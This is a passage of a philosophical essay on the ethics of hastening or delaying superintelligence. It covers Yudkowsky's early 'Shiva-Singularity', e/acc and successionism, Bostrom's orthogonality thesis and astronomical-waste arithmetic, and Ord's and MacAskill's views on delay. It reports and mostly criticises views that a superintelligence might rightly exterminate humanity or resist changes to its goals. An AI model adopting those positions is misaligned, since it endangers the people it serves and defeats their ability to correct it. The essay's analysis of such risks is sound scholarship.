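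In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky goes further and considers a singularity in which we know beforehand that any superintelligence will exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. He thought all of humanity might still share it as a goal, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He much preferred "Apotheosis", in which every human keeps growing forever. But he allowed that the superintelligences might be right to break people up for atoms, and that if so, people intelligent enough to understand the issue would agree and commit suicide.

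Yudkowsky could consider this because of what he called the "sovereignty of intelligence". A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and Yudkowsky believed he would get everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. He added that anyone who argues against trusting greater intelligence is relying on intelligence while denying its authority, because less developed minds would never have found the argument.

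This is a good argument for humility about one's values, but it doesn't show that intelligence is valuable in itself. A thermometer is useful for finding out whether a child has a fever, but that is no reason to make as many thermometers as possible. The argument also leaves open whether a mind that discovers what is good will act on that knowledge.

The comparison with old age is weaker still, because a person who dies of old age usually leaves behind children, friends and a world that carries on, while the Shiva-Singularity destroys those too. The successor also has to be "better" in some respect that matters. A critic replying to Yudkowsky on the mailing list said he would accept only a singularity in which he became one of the superhuman minds, and would prefer no singularity to being at the mercy of "posthuman Gods".

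### Goertzel's growth, e/acc and the successors

Few people have wanted to maximise intelligence alone. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) combined happiness with growth. He uses "transcension" for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. He first considered maximising total happiness in the cosmos, but worried that this might produce a "universal orgasm", an unending wave of pleasure with no thought or life in it. So he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and called the result Joyous Growth.

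Goertzel saw that this principle gives human beings very little protection. People are far from maximally happy, so a superintelligence following it might painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. He therefore added choice. Under the revised principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, an AI gives weight to what each mind wants for itself. But when two minds want incompatible things, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, which will presumably be the superintelligence more often than the human.

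Goertzel disagreed with the young Yudkowsky about what intelligence can find out. He thinks reason can work out which rules serve a basic ethical principle, but choosing the principle eventually takes something other than reason. If so, a machine a million times cleverer than us would have the same difficulty. Goertzel suggests that some principles are "attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different complex systems, and that this makes them seem more convincing. But parasites also arise in many different complex systems, so being common can't be enough to make something good.

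Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its doctrine is close to Goertzel's idea of growth. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as "Beff Jezos") and a co-author known as "Bayeslord", bases the doctrine on thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon and Bayeslord see life, intelligence and markets as further results of that tendency, and want people to advance it by building larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. They have no particular preference for biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

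The fact that physics tends towards an outcome doesn't show that people should pursue it. If the universe is going to produce ever greater civilisations anyway, it doesn't need a movement to help it, and if it isn't, the movement needs some other reason for wanting them. Energy use is also a poor measure of intelligence, since the sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses and isn't intelligent. Verdon and Bayeslord do say that the energy should be turned into something useful, but that makes usefulness the aim, and they have to explain what counts as useful.

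Other people accept AI successors without appealing to physics, a position often called successionism. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk titled *AI Succession* that people should plan for AI to take over from them and not resist it. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* compares AI to children, arguing that people have always identified with the next generation, however strange its future looked, and that this one may happen to be made of silicon. The article also discusses Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The article suggests that Musk may have accidentally said what human life is for, an idea very close to the opening of Yudkowsky's FAQ.

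The comparison with children is appealing and might be right for some AIs. But parents can expect much of themselves to survive in their children, who inherit their genes and grow up in their homes, and the parents normally survive the birth. Whether an AI would resemble us in the ways we care about depends on how people build it, so the time they spend building it again matters.

### What "net intelligence" would measure

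Anyone who wants to maximise intelligence has to say what quantity they are adding up. Tests like IQ don't provide one, because an IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. The scores of two people with an IQ of 100 can't be added to give the intelligence of one person with an IQ of 200.

Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a more general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

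Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments therefore count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

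Legg and Hutter's measure scores one agent at a time, and they didn't offer it as a measure of how good the universe is. A maximiser would still have to decide whether to add the scores of different minds, average them or look only at the highest. To see how much this choice matters, suppose we could measure intelligence in units of one average human, and compare two futures. In the shared world, 10 billion people live alongside a machine with an intelligence of 1 billion. In the machine-only world, the machine has killed the people, taken their resources and doubled its intelligence to 2 billion.

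| What counts | Shared world | Machine-only world | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 billion | 2 billion | Shared |
| Average | about 1.1 | 2 billion | Machine-only |
| Peak | 1 billion | 2 billion | Machine-only |
| Sum, if the lone machine makes nine copies of itself and copies count | 11 billion | 20 billion | Machine-only |
| Sum over minds that feel something, if machines feel nothing | 10 billion | 0 | Shared |

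The average is the most alarming of these measures to maximise, because killing the people would raise it from 1.1 to a billion even if the machine gained nothing else by it. If the goal is to maximise the peak, it doesn't matter whether people live, unless they use up something the machine could use. Only maximising the sum gives people any protection, and only until the machine can copy itself using few resources.

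It matters a great deal whether copies of a mind count. If each copy counts in full, the easiest way to improve the universe is to run the same program on more computers. If a copy adds nothing, deleting one of two identical minds is harmless. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter expected people to value a virtual life less once anyone could copy it cheaply. That is a plausible forecast about attitudes, but it doesn't settle what a copied life is worth, just as the low price of clean water doesn't make it worthless.

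The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which a machine could have without any experience. But he also thinks there was no beauty in the universe before anyone was aware of it. Someone who agrees with both statements can't simply want more intelligence, because a brilliant but unconscious civilisation would contain no beauty. Verdon and Bayeslord reply that conscious intelligences will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones in evolution. Nobody knows whether this is true, and if it were false, their doctrine would favour unconscious intelligences.

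These choices also affect how much a delay matters. If only the highest intelligence ever reached counts, a ten-year delay loses nothing as long as that level is still reached. If we add up intelligence over all of time, the delay loses only ten years of it. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would increase both the peak and the total, but it wouldn't be a reason to maximise one rather than the other.

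### Orthogonality

In December 1998 Nick Bostrom told Yudkowsky on the mailing list that he wasn't at all certain a superintelligence would be moral. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence that would rule this out. He granted that a sufficiently clever mind might recognise what is good, but said that whether it would act on this was a different question. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

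Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, and thought that fixed values would go wrong in unpredictable ways. An AI told to preserve humans, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive and screaming for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves. He gave a 1% chance that built-in constraints on the AI could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wrote that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He also said that any delay did damage, and that circumstances affected only how much.

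He was right that a badly chosen goal could be horrifying, and people who work on alignment still worry about it. But a search for correct answers needs a standard of correctness and a reason to act on the results, and designers can get those wrong too. His own warning that early errors might build up instead of cancelling out seems more like a reason to slow down.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the objection into his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi for ever, and one that makes as many paperclips as possible.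 He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than human ones.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. With that definition the thesis is hard to deny, since a good planner can plan for any goal. He takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he doesn't mind pain that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

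There are some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence* therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, doesn't refute the thesis either. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, a machine could know every moral fact and not care. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and anyone who fully grasps a moral fact must act on it, because a machine could be an excellent planner and lack the ability to grasp moral facts. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* leaves moral realism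 out, on the grounds that philosophers can't currently resolve it and that which motivations can exist is mainly an empirical question.

The best reply, which Yudkowsky himself made in 1999, is that real minds don't have separate parts for thinking and wanting. When people get angry with someone, he wrote, they acquire the goal of hitting him, but their opinion of him also changes. A mind's choices depend on everything it knows, so they change as it learns, and Yudkowsky called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera". He expected superintelligences to have no goal systems at all. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Varieties of Doom* suggests, more modestly, that a superintelligence organised like a human mind might recognise us as something like kin, but adds that this guarantees nothing, since humans aren't always nice to each other.

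Some minds may well change their goals as they get cleverer, and it is fair to raise this against anyone who imagines a superintelligence as a calculator with a fixed goal. But the goals would also have to change in the right direction, and some minds can be expected to resist change. Yudkowsky later illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a philosopher, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as a mind that changes its goals so that others will trust it, or one that already wants to become compassionate. Neither exception would help much if the machine didn't need our trust and had never wanted to be compassionate.

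The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely people are to build a bad one. Even so, it seriously weakens the idea that intelligence is a guide to the good, because a mind could work out what is good and still not act on it. The economist Bryan Caplan, responding to a list of Yudkowsky's claims about dangerous AI, found the wording of this one full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

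The thesis is not an argument against valuing intelligence purely for itself. Someone who does so would count a galaxy run by a brilliant paperclip maximiser as a success, and could point out that the maximiser would have to do a lot of science. I suspect very few people would be satisfied with this. Most would want their successors to stay curious even when curiosity no longer helped make paperclips, to feel something, and perhaps to like each other, so they want much more than intelligence.

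### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a boy, Yudkowsky often heard that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, since nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, and he recalls jumping to the conclusion that superintelligence must imply "supermorality". In December 2004 he admitted that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He suspected he would have been less mistaken if his parents and others hadn't kept repeating the cliché, because he had spent so much effort arguing against it.

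Yudkowsky changed his mind over several years. In March 1999 he still assumed that with enough superintelligence he would reach the same truth whatever ideas he had started from. By the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he had added that if there was no objective morality, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose. This addition undoes the FAQ's argument. Once he had a preference about what should happen if morality wasn't objective, that possibility no longer cancelled out, and Fabulich's objection applied to him too.

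In January 2002 Yudkowsky described the FAQ as "a bit obsolete" in light of *Creating Friendly AI*, his long study of how to design a benevolent AI. In the same discussion, he argued that answering the question about the meaning of life required knowing how evolution had accidentally produced creatures that ask it, and he no longer needed a superintelligence to start on the problem.

Yudkowsky (2008) reexamined the episode in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and other essays from that period. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he blames a double standard rather than his love of intelligence or technology. He had rejected other people's arguments for any flaw he could find, but had never looked as hard at his own. He believed he had shown that a meaningless life could be left out of the calculation, so he hadn't thought he needed to define "meaning" or "intelligence" properly. With so many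 lives at stake, he had felt obliged to continue with the best concepts he had.

Yudkowsky came to think that this last excuse was worthless. If a blank spot on your map hides a land mine, stepping on it will kill you, however good your reasons for not having looked. The number of people dying each day, or the approach of a war, doesn't make a superintelligence any easier to build safely. This is his main argument against hurrying, and it is right about the difficulty. It doesn't quite answer someone who is certain that the war is coming, because a poor chance of survival is still better than none. The reply to that person has to be that the deadline is wrong, as Yudkowsky's was.

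In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky had by then been making the book's case for almost two decades, and Soares did about half the work of making it readable for the general public. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky says he spent several years as an accelerationist before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". He still shares much of the Singularitarian dream but no longer supports rushing towards it. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since people can take the time to do the job properly.

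### Whether extinction by superintelligence would be bad

Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky now says about the danger and still want a Shiva-Singularity because they think human extinction wouldn't be so bad. The philosopher Émile Torres doubts that superintelligence will kill us but thinks the question of how bad our extinction would be deserves a proper answer. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a machine that kills everyone on Earth within a week, by means nobody can understand, and uses the atoms of their bodies for its own purposes.

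Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. We make a similar distinction when we fear a painful death but not being dead, or the other way round. Nearly everyone agrees that this way of going extinct would be bad, because it would cause suffering and cut lives short. They disagree about whether there is anything more to say:

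- On equivalence views, which Torres favours, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. If everybody freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
- On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss. Parfit thought that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the last 1% takes the whole future with it.
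- On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Most people who think this, including the philosopher David Benatar, still object to killing anyone to bring it about.

Anyone who holds an equivalence view would condemn the Shiva-Singularity outright, because eight billion people would die against their will and a splendid successor wouldn't make their deaths any less bad. Pro-extinctionists who object to killing would have to condemn it too.

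Further-loss views are the ones a successionist can use, because a successor might make up the loss. Torres cites estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible may not mind whether their ancestors were human or machines, and eight billion deaths are a negligible number next to 10^58 lives. Others locate the loss in unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, which a machine could presumably finish. The philosopher Hans Jonas locates it in the disappearance of beings who can take moral responsibility, so a successor would have to be able to take moral responsibility too. Whether a further-loss theorist who welcomes such successors counts as wanting human extinction depends partly on whether "humanity" includes the successors.

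All of this assumes that the successor has whatever we were afraid of losing. Bostrom's thesis means that nobody can take that for granted. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would kill all eight billion people and lose the future as well. In a gentler kind of succession, people would choose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines they had come to know and trust. This needn't involve killing anyone, and equivalence theorists would not object to it. But it would take at least a human lifetime, so people who want it have no need to rush.

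## Happiness as the thing to be maximised

Most people who want their successors to feel something would like the feelings to be good. For a total utilitarian, this is the whole aim. Total utilitarians add up the happiness of every mind that ever exists, subtract the suffering, and try to make the expected total as large as possible. If *wᵢ(t)* is how well off mind *i* is at time *t*, with suffering as a negative number, the value of a whole history is

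V = Σᵢ ∫ *wᵢ(t)* dt

If happiness is the thing to be maximised, a happy year lived on a computer in another galaxy a billion years from now counts for as much as a happy year on Earth today. A superintelligence might create far more happiness than it could preserve. Nick Bostrom concluded in 2003 that this is a reason to favour safety over speed, though it may look like a very strong reason to hurry.

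### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the suns that are now heating empty rooms. An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living good lives, and until it arrives the energy goes to waste. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, from three rough figures:

- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
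- A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10^42 operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second.

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. On these figures, 10^38 minds could run at the same time. If each lives for a century, delaying colonisation of the supercluster by a century means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

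He also gives a biological figure for readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person. Ten billion people around each star would make 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 lives. By comparison, the 150,000 deaths a day that moved Yudkowsky come to fewer than two a second.

The lost lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people who never exist, so they count only on the impersonal view. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living, and that a person's happiness doesn't count for less when many others are happy too or when it comes later. He thinks most of these conditions can be relaxed, as long as some significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

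If all this is right, bringing space settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delaying settlement, but many writers now use it to mean the loss if humanity never expands at all, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

### The price of a delay

Bostrom then compares what would be lost through delay with what would be lost through extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas extinction would lose everything. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a total utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and that reducing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

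We can check that figure. Suppose the usable future lasts *L* years, each year of it has the same value *v*, and failure is worth nothing. If we build a superintelligence now, with a chance *p* of success, the expected value is *pvL*. If we wait *T* years and this raises the chance of success by *d*, the expected value is (*p* + *d*)*v*(*L* − *T*). Waiting is better when

*d* > *pT* / (*L* − *T*)

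When *T* is small next to *L*, the right-hand side is about *pT/L*, which is at most *T/L*. With a future of a billion years, a ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one in 100 million.

For Bostrom's one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, the longest delay worth accepting is *L* × 0.01 / (*p* + 0.01). For a future of a billion years, this is exactly 10 million years if success is already 99% likely and almost 20 million if it is only 50% likely. Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is therefore correct, and rather low for a future lasting several billion years.

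The value of each year, *v*, has cancelled out. It makes no difference to the decision whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or a few thousand, so the enormous numbers at the start of the paper don't affect its conclusion about timing. Only the length of the future does:

| Length of the usable future | Gain in the chance of success that always justifies a ten-year delay | Delay that one percentage point always justifies |
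|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about 1 percentage point | about 10 years |
| 1 million years | 0.001 of a point | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001 of a point | 10 million years |

One way to resist Bostrom's conclusion is to argue that the future will be short. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. One way they do this, which he discusses in the interview *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, is by ignoring background risk. If humanity escapes one catastrophe, another may still destroy it a little later. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century forever. Humanity can then expect to last only about another 450 years, and a ten-year delay means losing about 2% of the future.

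The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. Singularitarians have a reason to believe this, since they expect a good superintelligence to prevent later disasters. But the case for caution holds even if this reply is wrong. If we had only 450 years left, a project with a 50% chance of success should still wait ten years if the wait would raise its chances to a little over 51%.

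If the future is long, the threshold is far below anything anyone can estimate. A total utilitarian can therefore ignore what is lost by waiting, so the argument from wasted starlight is too weak to matter. They should choose the date that gives the best chance of a happy future. If a ten-year delay would let a reckless developer overtake a careful one, or allow a terrible war to break out first, the same arithmetic supports hurrying just as strongly. Yudkowsky's argument about a coming superweapon therefore has the right form for a total utilitarian, although his forecast was wrong.

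A total utilitarian might see less reason to wait for an AI that would spare humanity, since a future with happy AIs and no people would count as a success too. But it would also take time to find out whether such AIs would be happy.

Bostrom has since written a paper more favourable to speed, based on the interests of people alive today. As Haggstrom observes in *Full speed ahead!*, that paper leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, so Bostrom has not withdrawn his 2003 argument there.

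### Ord's missing first year

Bostrom counts delay as a loss because stars burn through their fuel whether or not anyone uses their energy. Some other threats to humanity's survival have no fixed timetable, and progress might bring them sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord considers how this affects the case for progress in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought.

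Ord imagines a graph of humanity's quality of life over time, where the area under the curve is the value of the future. He then supposes that a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead, including science, the economy, institutions and morals, so the whole curve moves one year to the left.

Suppose civilisation has ten years left, with a quality of life of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. If progress moves forward by a year and the end comes on the same date as before, the yearly values run from 2 to 11 and the total rises to 65. If the end also comes a year earlier, they run only from 2 to 10 and the total falls to 54, because people have skipped the first year and gained nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

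An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast we progressed. Nuclear war, exhausted resources, or an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, such as a misaligned superintelligence, would come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely or claim that progress is bad. He objects that the standard case for progress ignores whether progress would bring the end sooner, usually by assuming that the future is infinite. He finds this "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme", because each year's benefits are taken from the next year and the loss is put off forever.

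A supporter of progress can reply by weighing the possibility that the end date is fixed, which has probability *f*, against the possibility that it isn't. Moving ahead by a year always loses one year at today's quality, and with probability *f* it gains one year at the final quality. If life at the end will be 1,000 times as good as now, the trade is worthwhile even if *f* is only one in 500, since the expected net gain is 1,000/500 − 1 = 1 year at today's quality.

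This is a good reply, and it means someone who expects a wonderful future can accept Ord's argument and still favour general progress. But the gain equals one extra year like this one. If most of a billion-year future is 1,000 times as good as the present, raising the risk of losing it by about one in a trillion would cancel the gain.

Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting us from natural disasters. Ord would be delighted to see this shown, but he says there is little natural extinction risk to remove, while progress seems to be adding larger risks. His argument is also about advancing everything together. Building a superintelligence early, while laws and moral ideas stay where they are, advances only one part. Ord warns that if progress as a whole were bad but some kinds were good, the other kinds would probably be even worse than the whole.

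Discounting would give speed much more weight. Suppose we value happiness 2% less for each year we have to wait for it. A ten-year delay then reduces the future's value by about 18%, so a project with a 50% chance of success should wait only if waiting would raise that chance to at least 61%. Many economic models include such a discount, but Ord thinks it is a poor foundation for a defence of progress because it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Utilitarians mostly agree, since a headache in 2100 will hurt as much as one now.

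### Whether happiness adds up

All these calculations assume that there is such a thing as total happiness. Anissimov tries to measure it in *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, written in about 2004 for people who hope to live for thousands of years. He supposes that an average person would trade five ordinary days for a five-minute "peak experience", such as finishing a book, and values each at 1,000 "utiles". At that rate, an 80-year life comes to about 6 million utiles. He then adds up the benefits of longer lives for everyone and concludes that preventing extinction is a better use of money than research on ageing. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a quadrillion people may live in the future, the donation saves a billion lives in expectation.

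Swapping days for minutes makes sense within one life, because the same person gives up the days and enjoys the minutes. It's less clear what the swap means between two people. If I have a headache all week so that you can enjoy a concert, nobody experiences both and finds the concert worth the headache.

Utilitarians reply that being impartial means judging an outcome as if you would live every life in it, one after another. A trade-off between two people then becomes a trade-off within one very long life. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has used a version of this argument, but in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) he points out that it also causes trouble for total utilitarianism. Given fixed resources, a total utilitarian should find the kind of life that produces the most happiness per unit of resources and make as many exact copies of it as possible. But someone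 who was going to live all those lives would surely want some variety.

In MacAskill's new theory, value depends partly on the variety of experiences. He pictures kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, but extra light adds less value where the wheel is already bright. Critics find this too tidy, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to treating experiences as a map that someone can measure and score.

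If MacAskill is right, delay does even less harm than Bostrom thought. Suppose value rises with the square root of the resources people use. A delay that wastes 1% of the resources then loses only about 0.5% of the value, while extinction still loses all of it. The same is true of any theory on which each additional unit of a good adds less value than the last.

Delay would lose value in this way only if value grew faster than resources. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) calls theories of this kind very implausible. They could imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting to settle space very slightly sooner.

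Someone might deny that happiness adds up across people. That would remove both the astronomical case for speed and Bostrom's case for safety, so the choice between speed and safety would depend on other things, such as what we owe to people alive now.

### Averages and suffering

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is the Repugnant Conclusion. However wonderful a population's lives are, total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better, because its total happiness is higher. Many people find this absurd. One alternative is to maximise average happiness, which at first seems to make the size and length of the future irrelevant.

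Maximising average happiness still favours caution, provided future people are better off than we are. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far with an average happiness of 5, and a good future would hold 100 trillion people with an average of 10. The average over all of history would then be about 9.995. If we delay that future while another billion people live at level 5, the average falls by about 0.00005. If we go extinct now, it stays at 5. A delay of that length therefore raises the expected average if it increases the chance of the good future by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point.

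Averaging also has absurd results. In a world where everyone is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder would count as an improvement. Another alternative is a critical-level view, which counts only the happiness in each life above some positive minimum. On this view, a future full of happy digital minds that each exist for a few minutes might be worse than an empty one. Designers would need to know which theory was right, or at least avoid building something that is terrible according to several of them. More time would make this easier.

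People with suffering-focused views give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. They have a serious reason to dislike delay, because today's suffering, including that of tens of billions of farmed animals a year, continues in the meantime. If a superintelligence would reliably end all this, they would want it soon. But a civilisation that spreads through space could cause suffering on a far larger scale, for instance if people owned digital minds and treated them the way they treat software now. Extinction might not be the outcome these people fear most, so they would want developers to spend any extra time preventing futures worse than extinction.

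MacAskill would give suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, but he expects people to create suffering less often than they miss chances to create good things. He therefore suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom later estimated that even if humanity never settles space and no minds run on computers, an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 10^−8 × 10^16 = 100 million lives. Taken literally, this could justify letting millions of people die for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating this reasoning as a guide to policy.

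Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. MacAskill gives an extreme case in *The Saturation View*. Total utilitarians must prefer a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering to the certainty of a billion galaxies of bliss, as long as the outcome with the remaining 0.00001% chance is good enough.

Bostrom's case for safety over speed doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The size of the future cancels out of the comparison, and ten years of alignment work might change the odds by several percentage points. Fanaticism is a bigger worry when someone weighs the distant future against helping people alive today, or estimates the effect of a single donation.

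A more general answer is to put an upper limit on value. MacAskill and Guive Assadi discuss this in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), using the example of a "Common-sense utopia": a hundred billion happy, free people in a peaceful and unspoilt solar system. They don't think any future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If Common-sense utopia is already close to the limit, a tiny chance of something bigger adds little expected value. Delay also matters very little, because a civilisation that will get close to the limit anyway loses almost nothing by starting ten years late.

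Limits on value have their own problems. If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, what we should do today may depend on how many happy aliens there are. A matching limit on badness is also hard to believe, since a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi point out that about 10^22 star systems are within reach. If Common-sense utopia is near the ceiling and badness has no floor, even a one in 10^22 chance that someone will fill them all with suffering gives human survival a negative expected value. They take this as a reason to doubt the ceiling.

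### Whether survival is enough

Bostrom argues that total utilitarians should minimise existential risk. This rule works well if any civilisation that survives will end up close to the best one possible, but MacAskill doubts that it will. His estimates in *Better Futures* are that our chance of surviving this century is probably above 80%, but that the future, if we survive, will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the future's expected value would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would add two percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much.

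The 10% figure is a judgement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse support by arguing that a good future needs many things to go right together. They imagine a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, such as freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is a half, but the average product is about 3% of the maximum. A galaxy of blissful machines would miss almost all the possible value if knowledge and friendship matter as well as happiness, but if only happiness matters, a rich culture full of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more of it.

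Bostrom has suggested that civilisations above a certain standard might all approach the best path over time, because people with vast resources and plenty of wise advice could correct their mistakes. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such people might not want to. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and ignore it, or arrange never to hear the arguments. Groups with different values might also divide up space between them, which would leave the future only partly good for ever.

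One example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later year 5% worse. If the future without this government is worth 1 if humanity survives, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. Anyone who considers only existential risk would wrongly accept it.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, objected that most of the worrying permanent mistakes would eliminate more than 90% of the future's value. They would then already count as existential catastrophes. Part of the disagreement is then about how to define the term, but Bostrom's rule also becomes much harder to follow, because a developer has to do more than keep everyone alive.

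MacAskill's figures make the case for patience even stronger. If the usable future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% justifies a delay of about 12 million years, and raising the quality of the future from 10% to 11% justifies a delay of about 91 million years.

Time helps only if people can use it, though, and an intelligence explosion might leave them very little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of progress compressed into ten years, in which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the US would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within a day.

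MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes slowing the intelligence explosion so that people don't have to settle the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other solar systems in a few months. But it also suggests speeding up AI in democracies so that autocracies don't dominate the world afterwards. By MacAskill's figures, if a democratic lead would raise the quality of the future from 10% to 11%, it would be worth having even if rushing to get it reduced humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 73%.

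## The lives of people already alive

Bostrom's 2003 case for caution rests on how long the future could be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the person-affecting view, counting only people already alive. He concludes that launching a superintelligence could lengthen their lives on average even if it would very probably kill them all. Like the young Yudkowsky, he starts from the number of people dying every day, but his argument doesn't depend on a coming war.

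### Surgery or Russian roulette

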